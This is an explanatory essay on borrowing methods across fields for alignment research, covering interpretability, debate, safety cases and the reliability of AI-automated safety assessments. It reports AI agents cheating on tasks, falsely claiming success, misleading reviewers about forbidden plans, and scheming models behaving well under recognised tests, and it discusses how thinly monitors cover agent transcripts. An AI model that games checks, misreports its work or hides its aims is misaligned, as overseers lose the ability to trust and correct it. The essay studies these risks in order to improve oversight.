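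In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions. They had used the standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the thousands of comparisons involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Interpretability researchers had taken a method from neuroscience when a well-known warning about such methods was also available there. This case resembles the hidden refutations on Davies's list of undiscovered public knowledge. It suggests that anyone who borrows a method should also search the field it came from for the ways it can fail.

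The premise came into question in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was a circuit in an image model that seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata helped find the circuit in 2019 and now thinks it was ordinary generalisation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main role, if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

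Working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tried neurons on safety tasks. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

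The case against superposition is not settled. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept in Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), that some neurons are polysemantic. They found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear function, the whole would still be very hard to follow.

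Everyone in this dispute accepts the mathematics of dictionary learning, but they disagree about whether language models meet its conditions. The resemblance that made the link attractive could not settle that question. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but for a more modest purpose. Marks agrees that they are closer to clustering, which sorts data into groups that may suggest hypotheses, than to a way of finding the model's true concepts.

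### Interactive proofs and AI debate

In the 1980s, complexity theorists, who study how much computing a problem requires, began to work on interactive proofs. In these, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier can check claims it could not have worked out itself, because a few well-chosen questions will probably expose a false one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI in a similar way. Two AI systems would argue for different answers, and a human judge would decide which had won.

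Suppose one debater defends an answer with a calculation of 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has one step left to check. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A judge who reads a single argument with no opponent can settle only problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

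The proof assumes a judge who applies fixed rules without error, whereas people have biases and get tired. It also assumes debaters who can find any flaw. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that, in debates between people, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate, even though the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since designed new rules to deal with this, but their 2025 version works only for arguments that do not depend on very small differences in probability.

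Experiments partially support debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weak language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. These experiments needed questions with known answers, whereas debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answer. Debate has much better theory than most alignment proposals, but it remains unconfirmed for that use as of 2026.

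### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to persuade the regulator that the platform is safe enough, and following a list of rules is not enough to do that.

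AI researchers adopted this burden of proof and the usual structure, in which a main claim divides into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even though it could do harm, and trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

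When alignment researchers borrowed the safety case from engineering, they had to change the evidence much more than the layout. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of similar valves. There are few such records for language models, and a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Most AI safety cases so far have been templates and sketches. Anthropic came closer to a full case in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

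Researchers can't test a safety case in a few hours, as they can a training method, and accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Safety cases have also failed in the field they came from. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people responsible for it had largely assumed that the aircraft was already safe. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily write a safety case the same way. As of 2026, developers and governments are familiar with safety cases, but nobody has confirmed that using them makes AI safer.

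### Analogies and chains of terms

Debate has no linking term like the blood viscosity that connects fish oil to Raynaud's. A program that compared complexity theory with research on supervising AI might have found "proof" or "game" in both, but neither word is very informative. The analogy depends on matching the verifier to the human, the prover to the AI system, and limited computing power to limited human time. Someone could supply a linking term such as "weak judge of a strong adviser", but only after noticing the analogy. The same is largely true of safety cases. Sparse coding comes closest to the ABC model, since "sparse" and "neuron" appear in both literatures, though "neuron" would also have produced many useless links.

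Smalheiser argued in 2012 that the ABC model, while not wrong, is only one of several models that LBD could use. *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science* (Aamot, 2014) reports his further criticism that reasoning over explicit relations, such as "drug X inhibits enzyme Y", leads to small steps close to what is already known. He thought people tend to make discoveries through analogies and more abstract similarities. The three alignment cases fit his description of human discovery well, although people chose them as examples of successful borrowing and may remember striking analogies better than small steps.

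Software can handle some analogies. Aamot describes a system by Cohen and colleagues that represents medical concepts and relations as long lists of numbers and answers questions of the form "x is to what as y is to z?" It learned from relations that SemRep had extracted from more than eight million Medline records, so even this system needed resources that exist mainly for biomedicine.

### What biomedicine had

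| Resource | Biomedicine | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled vocabulary | Medical Subject Headings and a larger thesaurus that merges synonyms | None in general use |
| Index | Medline, with abstracts in a standard format | Papers, forum posts and company blogs on many sites |
| Standard relations | "Treats", "causes", "inhibits" and others, which SemRep can extract | No agreed set |

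Standard relations let researchers write rules that are more specific than "A is linked to B". Under the "maybe treats" rule, an example Aamot gives, a drug may treat a disease if the disease causes a change in the body and the drug causes the opposite change. But these resources can introduce errors. One program misread "mg" (milligram) as magnesium, which made it look better than it was at rediscovering the link between magnesium and migraine.

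Aamot wanted to apply LBD to the effects of climate change on ocean food webs and on the sea's ability to store carbon. The subject looked ideal because biologists, chemists and climate scientists all study it but rarely read one another's papers. However, they also use different terms, and Aamot knew of no language-processing tools for the subject and no index that covered all of it. Vocabularies existed for some of the disciplines, but combining them would have taken a lot of work.

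The findings were also harder to connect. A medical result often fits into three parts, such as "a fatty acid", "affects" and "the narrowing of blood vessels". A typical ocean result also includes a condition. For example, more dissolved organic carbon of a certain kind reduces carbon storage if something limits the growth of bacteria. A program that drops the condition will connect findings that are never true of the same water. Aamot planned a master's thesis in which software would learn a vocabulary from the abstracts and be tested by time slicing, but the paper reports no results from this.

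Alignment findings also depend on conditions. For example, the expectation–maximisation method improved weak-to-strong supervision for a small model but not for Claude Sonnet 4, and a database of three-part relations could not record that difference.

Literature-based discovery (LBD) has worked better in materials science. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Tshitoyan and colleagues, who trained word embeddings on millions of abstracts, without giving the program any chemistry in advance, and used them to find materials that might turn heat into electricity. When the researchers restricted the program to older papers, its proposals anticipated some later findings, but Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) notes a lack of new discoveries made by looking forward from the current literature. Materials science has an advantage over alignment because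 a chemical formula means the same thing in every paper.

### Alignment's literature as raw material

The dispute over neurons shows how much of alignment's literature a conventional index would miss. Cammarata's essay and its technical companion are on Goodfire's website, Shone and Dunlap's work is on an Anthropic blog, and inneratom-ai replied on the forum LessWrong. DeepMind's team posted its negative result informally because it did not think the material suited a paper. Marks objected in an exchange on X, which he copied into the comments on DeepMind's post. An LBD program limited to conference abstracts would find the case for sparse autoencoders much more easily than the case against them.

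Even a field only a few years old can contain undiscovered public knowledge, because useful results can also go unnoticed in papers on other subjects. In the discussion where Marks objected, another researcher described experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified text well but gave directions that were useless for steering a model. Subtracting the average activity for one class from the average for the other worked much better for steering. These results were published only as one figure in a larger paper, and the researcher later thought they should have been a separate paper.

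Negative results are a particular problem because nobody knows how many stay in private documents, although the DeepMind and *takeaways* posts record some in detail. Companies also keep some of their model designs secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether published findings apply to them. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

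The meanings of terms also shift. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* was written after two conversations in which people treated "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms. Superposition is only one explanation for polysemanticity, and the post gives three others. A program that merged the two words, as LBD software merges synonyms in medicine, could not represent Cammarata's argument, which largely accepts that neurons are polysemantic but rejects superposition as the explanation.

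### Can language models do without a fixed vocabulary?

A language model can recognize without a thesaurus that "verifier" and "human judge" can play the same role, and it can read a forum post as easily as an abstract. According to Elicit, a researcher can also give the model the context and constraints of a problem along with a starting term, which might help with conditions like those in Aamot's ocean findings. If so, many of the advantages biomedicine had over alignment may no longer matter.

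GPT-5 linked a theorem from statistics to approximate Pareto sets, and Claude used the 2010 sparse-coding algorithm. These are some good evidence that models can connect ideas from different fields, and older literature-based discovery (LBD) programs would probably have missed both connections. But they are single successes with no count of failures, and both join fields that share a good deal of mathematics. Theorizer's backtest gives a success rate, but the system drew only on AI papers.

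Giving a current model the literature of 2017 to see whether it proposes debate would be a nearly worthless test, because every current model has already read about debate. To avoid this kind of leakage, sociologists who study historical texts often still use word embeddings, an older method that takes so little compute that they can train a separate set on each period. Embeddings trained only on papers up to 2017 could show whether complexity theory and AI supervision looked close at the time, but not how a verifier resembles a human judge. A language model trained from scratch on old text might be able to explain this resemblance, but Elicit considers training one too expensive for most academic groups. Until somebody pays for one, the better test is to record the links a model proposes now and see which of them hold up.

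## Why errors in automated alignment research may go unnoticed

In the weak-to-strong study that Anthropic summarised, a server scored every method the agents tried. A link between alignment and a distant field usually has no such score, so somebody has to judge whether it is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving argue that such judgements could be wrong without anyone noticing, and that a developer might then deploy a dangerous model believing it was safe. There is good evidence for one part of their argument, that AI models tend to make the same mistakes, but the evidence for the rest is weaker.

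### The argument

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to do alignment research on the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

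This plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues set both problems aside. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue as follows:

1. Alignment research depends on judgements that people cannot reliably check.
2. Reviewers remove the errors they can see, so the errors left in finished research are the ones reviewers miss.
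3. AI agents share weights and training data, so their errors are correlated, and many results can be wrong for the same reason.
4. A developer may act on a wrong safety assessment before anyone corrects it.

Proving that the agents are honest would therefore not answer the argument.

### Judgements that are hard to supervise

A task is "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether it does. But human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise tasks.

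Bowkis and colleagues give two main examples from alignment. One is deciding what a measurement implies. Developers cannot test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how far the results carry over. The other is combining many uncertain results into a single estimate of risk.

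They cite the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, as an example of experts agreeing and still being wrong. There is some evidence closer to alignment. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reconstruction of a real incident with AI agents, found that standard alignment tests do not measure most of the behaviours involved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, adds that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The substitutes are therefore imperfect, but it is unknown how often researchers draw the wrong conclusion from them.

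### Errors that survive review

Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Four obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain, so review raises the share of errors that are subtle from one in five to about four in five.

This also happens in research by people. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, because developers train agents on human approval, which teaches them to avoid exactly the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think of. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model taking it what is being tested. Later, agents may use arguments that people cannot follow.

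The second premise is almost true by definition, but the comparison with human research needs evidence. Nobody has measured whether finished AI research contains more subtle errors than finished human research, and training on approval could also reduce the total number of errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents' work can contain many errors, but researchers caught all of the errors counted here, so we can't use the figures to estimate how many go unnoticed.

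People also read very little of what agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These figures cover agent activity in general, and the monitors look for harmful behaviour, not mistaken conclusions, so the share of research findings that people check could be much higher.

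### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the third premise with ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely, but all ten may assume the same theory of how AI assistants behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions could be wrong at once, even if every experiment was sound.

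They give no numbers, so the ones below are invented:

- Before anyone reads the papers, the chance that the new agent is scheming is 50%.
- Each paper reports one test, and an agent that is not scheming always passes.
- A scheming agent passes half the time if the paper's main assumption is right, and always if it is wrong.
- Each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong.

A scheming agent therefore passes a single test with probability (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.55. If the ten papers rest on ten unrelated assumptions, the agent passes all ten tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent with ten passes is scheming is then 0.0025 / (1 + 0.0025), or about 0.25%.

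If all ten papers rest on the same assumption, the chance of passing them all is (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) + (0.1 × 1), or about 0.101. The chance that the agent is scheming is then 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%.

| Papers, all reassuring | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

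Each paper is equally reliable in both columns. A developer who would accept a 1% risk would deploy the agent after ten papers if it thought their assumptions were separate, but the real risk could be 9% if the papers share an assumption. Another 90 papers would hardly reduce that risk. Testing the shared assumption would help far more. If its chance of being wrong fell from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten papers would fall to about 1.1%.

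Readers who know that AI research is unreliable may give every paper less weight, which offers some protection. For example, a cautious reader might assume that a scheming agent would pass each test 80% of the time instead of 55%. After ten papers, this reader would put the risk at 9.7%, close to the right answer. After 50 papers, the estimate would fall to about 0.001%, while the real risk would still be 9%. A fixed discount on each paper can't make up for an assumption that all the papers share when agents can write hundreds of them.

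### How much models' errors overlap

The third premise has the most data behind it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that trend has continued, checking one leading model with another may now give less protection than it did in 2025.

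Combining several models' answers doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Weak models probably lowered the vote's accuracy, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Averaging didn't help much either in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models made rough numerical estimates. Averaging 15 models should cut their bias almost fourfold if the biases are independent, but on two sets of questions it hardly cut the bias.

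But people also fall for tempting wrong answers, so the argument holds only if AI errors are more correlated than human ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The real gap is probably smaller. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who always give answers near 50% will both be far too low when the answer is yes and far too high when it is no, so their errors will be highly correlated even if they used different information. The human range also comes from earlier research, which may have measured errors differently. It seems likely that models share more errors than people do, but 0.77 against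 0.3 is weak evidence of how much more. All four studies used questions with short answers, and nobody has measured the overlap in errors in alignment research itself.

### When the correction comes too late

In science, later work usually corrects bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

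Randomised trials give medicine a strong way to correct errors. More studies of women who had chosen to take hormones would only have repeated the misleading association between oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease. The Women's Health Initiative trial could expose it because it assigned the treatment at random. Women had been taking hormones for years by then, so the correction came late, but doctors could still change their advice.

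Alignment researchers can run something like a trial on a training method. Testing whether a powerful new model is scheming is much harder, because a scheming model has reason to behave well in any test it recognises. The decisive evidence is how the model behaves when it could do serious harm, and researchers may not see that until after deployment. By then, the model may also have helped write the safety assessment for its successor.

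No data can yet confirm this fourth premise, because it is a prediction about models more capable than today's. Some failures come with earlier warnings. Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of AI agents in limited, containable ways. Developers can learn from such incidents, but a model that was good at hiding its aims might not give any warning of this kind.

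### Shared sources in recombined literature

Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss literature-based discovery. Their argument seems to apply to it, but this is an inference that nobody has tested.

Suppose an agent proposes 40 links between economics and alignment, all based on the same three papers about how factories respond to inspections. If one of those papers is wrong, every link that relies on it loses its support. Someone who sees 40 links that agree could easily count them as 40 independent pieces of evidence, when there are at most three.

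The ABC model does not prevent one paper's findings from being counted as separate lines of support. If a single paper had reported the effects of fish oil on both blood viscosity and platelets, the matrix version would still count two routes to Raynaud's syndrome. Systems that rank proposals by their number of linking terms would treat the second route as extra support.

Whole research programmes can share an assumption in the same way. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders assumed superposition, and if Cammarata is right that the field misread the evidence for it, many separate papers become less convincing. An agent that recombined those papers would rely on the same assumption. If the same language model found the links, wrote the arguments for them and then judged them, its approval would add little evidence that they were sound. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge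 tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Evidence from distant fields could also be more independent. A psychology experiment on people doesn't depend on the usual assumptions of machine learning, so a result that agrees with an alignment finding may support it more strongly than another machine-learning paper would. Much of this advantage is lost if the agent starts from the alignment finding and searches psychology for something that fits, as in closed discovery.

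### Can measurement get round the problem?

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of their August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They chose failures for which "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This is a good reply for those failures, and the gains on withheld benchmarks support it. But a benchmark score is only one piece of evidence in a safety assessment, and someone still has to judge what it implies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are stand-ins for how a deployed model behaves, and that new or rare failures have no benchmark. They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

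The safeguards against cheating also relied on AI judgement. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also approved their code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. Of the 39 methods it confirmed as cheating, 26 had re-run the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The count would miss any cheating that Opus 4.8 didn't recognise, so the true rate could be higher than 2.4%.

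Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, thinks researchers can make much of alignment measurable. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he suggests compensating for models' poor research judgement by letting them try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times. Replication is good at exposing lucky results but can fail to test an assumption that all the replications share. Leike also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

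The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) for automating empirical work first. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they check whether a number improved, and in ordinary science they use experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is ordinary science by this standard, so he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. The automated researchers could then run a great many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research.

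He suggests, for example, keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data and then seeing whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

Carlsmith agrees with much of what Bowkis and colleagues later wrote, including that a safety case is partly conceptual and that a serious error in one might leave no second chance. The main question is whether a checking method that works on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify this directly. They also think that debate cannot yet combine many uncertain results whose errors are correlated. Carlsmith's proposed experiments would provide some evidence on whether checking methods carry over, and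 they seem worth running even if they can't settle the question.

Cotton-Barratt's view that choosing what to measure is conceptual work weakens the reply from Chen and colleagues. If he is right, a benchmark still depends on fallible human judgment, because a person decided what it should contain. Cotton-Barratt concludes that if empirical work is automated first, specifying better things to measure becomes more valuable. Other disciplines may well have useful measures, such as psychologists' tests for lying, but someone would still have to decide whether a test designed for people is valid for a language model.

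## How to check a proposed link between fields

Even when no benchmark covers a proposed link, researchers can read its sources, look for earlier versions of it, and test whether the judges who approve it would also approve nonsense. Each check misses many errors, but several together can work well if they don't all fail for the same reason.

### A worked example

In an example with invented inputs, an agent proposes 1,000 links between economics and alignment, of which 20 are true. A language-model judge accepts every true link and rejects half of the false ones, which matches the best specificity that Ahmed and colleagues measured. Researchers then run an experiment on each accepted link. The experiment confirms 80% of the true links (its power) and 5% of the false ones (its error rate). A second group repeats the experiment on every link that passed.

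| Stage | True links left | False links left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Accepted by the judge | 20 | 490 | 3.9% |
| Confirmed by one experiment | 16 | about 25 | 40% |
| Confirmed by an independent repeat | about 13 | about 1 | 91% |
| Confirmed by a repeat that shares a flaw | about 13 | about 13 | 50% |

The judge is poor but useful, because it halves the number of experiments without losing a true link. Even with a 5% error rate, six in ten of the links confirmed in the first round are false, because so many of the links tested were false. Retesting the confirmed links takes only about 41 experiments, compared with 510 in the first round, and raises precision to 91%.

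In the last row, half of the false links passed the first experiment because of a flaw in the test, such as a benchmark that rewards short answers. If the second group uses the same benchmark, all of those links pass again. A third experiment with the same flaw would reject another fifth of the true links and keep nearly all the false ones, so precision would fall to about 45%.

Even the successful version misses about seven of the 20 true links, so researchers should record a link that fails one of these experiments as unconfirmed.

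The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the cited papers | Sources that don't exist or don't support the claim | Reading time |
| Search under other fields' terms | Links that are already in print | A few cents per automatic check, plus a specialist's time |
| Write down a prediction and a refuting result | Explanations and measures chosen afterwards | Writing time |
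| Mix in decoy links | Judges who accept almost anything | Building and judging the decoys |
| Run a cheap test | Links with a false premise | Minutes or hours of computing |
| Use a sealed test | Methods that work only on the data used to develop them | New data, which researchers can use only once |
| Repeat independently | Luck, and flaws in one group's methods | Another full experiment |
| Try larger models | Effects that depend on the size of the model | Much more computing |

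### Reading the cited papers

Authors often misreport the papers they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with their sources. About 17% of the statements were wrong in some way, and 8% were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support them at all. The rate has not changed since the 1980s. A link that follows the ABC model needs at least two cited statements. If each has an 8% chance of being seriously wrong, about 15% of links depend on at least one seriously wrong statement.

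Language models also invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, in which the share with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. It also cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

After confirming that a cited paper exists, someone still has to open it and find the passage that supports the link. Of the 28 real papers that Gemini Pro named in a test by Ahmed and colleagues, only 21 supported the hypothesis in question, and it quoted only one accurately.

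The number of findings behind each step also matters, because a single result that nobody has repeated is a weak basis for a link, even if it is cited accurately. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* covers 51,292 published claims about how a drug affects a gene, and 89% of them rest on a single published finding.

A source may also be out of date. Lists of retractions and corrections help, but they have gaps, and a language model may rely on them too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. They deleted half of the entries recording these replacements from the official record, then asked models to check answers that cited the old standards. In the 24 cases with a deleted entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 errors when it had only the titles,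 dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. When it also had the incomplete record, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three models caught most of the errors it had made them miss, but they also raised some false alarms.

Nobody has run the same test on scientific papers, but the result suggests having the judge read the documents before seeing any list. *SKiM-GPT*, a recent LBD system for biomedicine, has a similar reading step, in which a language model evaluates whether the literature supports each link the system proposes.

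### Searching under other fields' terms

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) points out that some research agents search for earlier work using keywords from an idea, so they can easily miss a paper that uses different ones. This is especially likely with links between fields. Take the link discussed earlier between surprise factory inspections and AI models that behave better when they detect a test. An economist might have published it under "monitoring", a psychologist under "observer effects" and a machine-learning researcher under "evaluation awareness". A careful researcher would state the idea without jargon, translate it into each field's vocabulary, and then ask a specialist in each field what they would call it.

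In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well automatic checks recognise old ideas in new words. They had a language model rewrite each of 95 recent AI papers as four new proposals, disguised to different degrees, for a total of 380. The lightest disguise changed only the voice, and the heaviest started from a different theory and left out exact numbers. Each check received a proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers, first with the original paper in the pool and then without it. They also tested the checks on 400 model-written ideas that were absent from earlier papers but that researchers later published at least in part.

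| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected | Still rejected without the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| Filter from the 2024 trial by Si and colleagues | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96.0% |

The last two checks caught every copy, but the filter from the 2024 trial did so by rejecting nearly everything, so the first column alone is not enough to compare the checks.

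Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, which divides a proposal into separate claims and compares each with claims in earlier papers. This suits proposed links between fields, because they consist mostly of known parts. When Liu and colleagues inserted one published contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov still passed 91, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. ClaimNov's final verdict costs about one cent.

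The results are weak evidence of how well the checker could search for the original paper, because that paper was always among the 20 or so it was given. Finding it among millions is much harder. All the papers were also about AI, and the same model wrote the disguises and judged them.

Plagiarism software is no substitute for reading the papers. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes a system where research agents share their papers, ran three plagiarism detectors on the abstracts of the agents' best papers and found no copying. A manual reading of the papers showed mostly small changes to existing algorithms.

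An earlier paper on the same link may already contain the result, which can save an experiment. *A Resource of Quantitative Functional Annotation for Homo sapiens Genes* searched the literature for evidence on 36 new predictions about what particular genes do. It judged 14 to be true or likely true and eight to be false or likely false. It found nothing either way on the other 14, so only those still needed an experiment. The precision is 39% if the undecided predictions count as wrong, and 64% if they are left out.

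### Writing down what would refute the link

Before running an experiment, researchers should write down what the link predicts and what result would count against it. For the inspection example, the prediction might be that models trained with unannounced tests will behave more consistently than models trained with announced ones. The researchers would also name the benchmark, the number of runs and the smallest difference that matters, and state that anything smaller counts against the link.

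Without such a plan, researchers can easily find some measure on which a link passes. If a false link has a 5% chance of passing on any one measure, it has a 23% chance of passing on at least one of five independent measures. In the worked example, about 111 false links would then survive the first experiment instead of 25, and precision would fall from 40% to about 13%.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments with agents are open to the same abuses that increased false positives in research on people. Researchers can stop an experiment when the result looks good, switch to another outcome, or report only the runs that worked. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, add that agents make it very easy to keep revising an analysis until it supports a claim. They want agents to spend their effort looking for ways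 the claim could fail.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) introduces POPPER, a system that does something close to this. Its agents test a hypothesis by trying to falsify it, and the user sets a limit on the error rate in advance. This guarantee is valuable, but it only limits the share of all false hypotheses that pass. Most of the hypotheses that pass could still be false, as the worked example shows.

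In their August study, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before training the model. The paper had to give the reasons for the method, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system then froze the text and later published it beside the result, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. A monitor, also a language model, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any way that mattered. If an agent edited the code, it had to seek approval again.

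These frozen papers kept the description honest, but they contained no predicted outcome and no result that would count as a refutation, so they didn't commit the agent to anything the experiment could contradict. Chen and colleagues also didn't run the agents without the rule, so its effect is unknown. Adding a numerical prediction would take almost no extra work.

Preregistering a test doesn't correct a biased measure. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) preregistered a long series of tests, which seemed to confirm that small experiments helped Claude models propose hypotheses that were both surprising and true. They later discovered that their measure of surprise was biased, and the gain disappeared when they corrected it.

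### Decoy links

Judges, whether people or models, should also see links that are known to be false, without being told which. The share of these decoys that a judge accepts is a direct estimate of the judge's false-positive rate.

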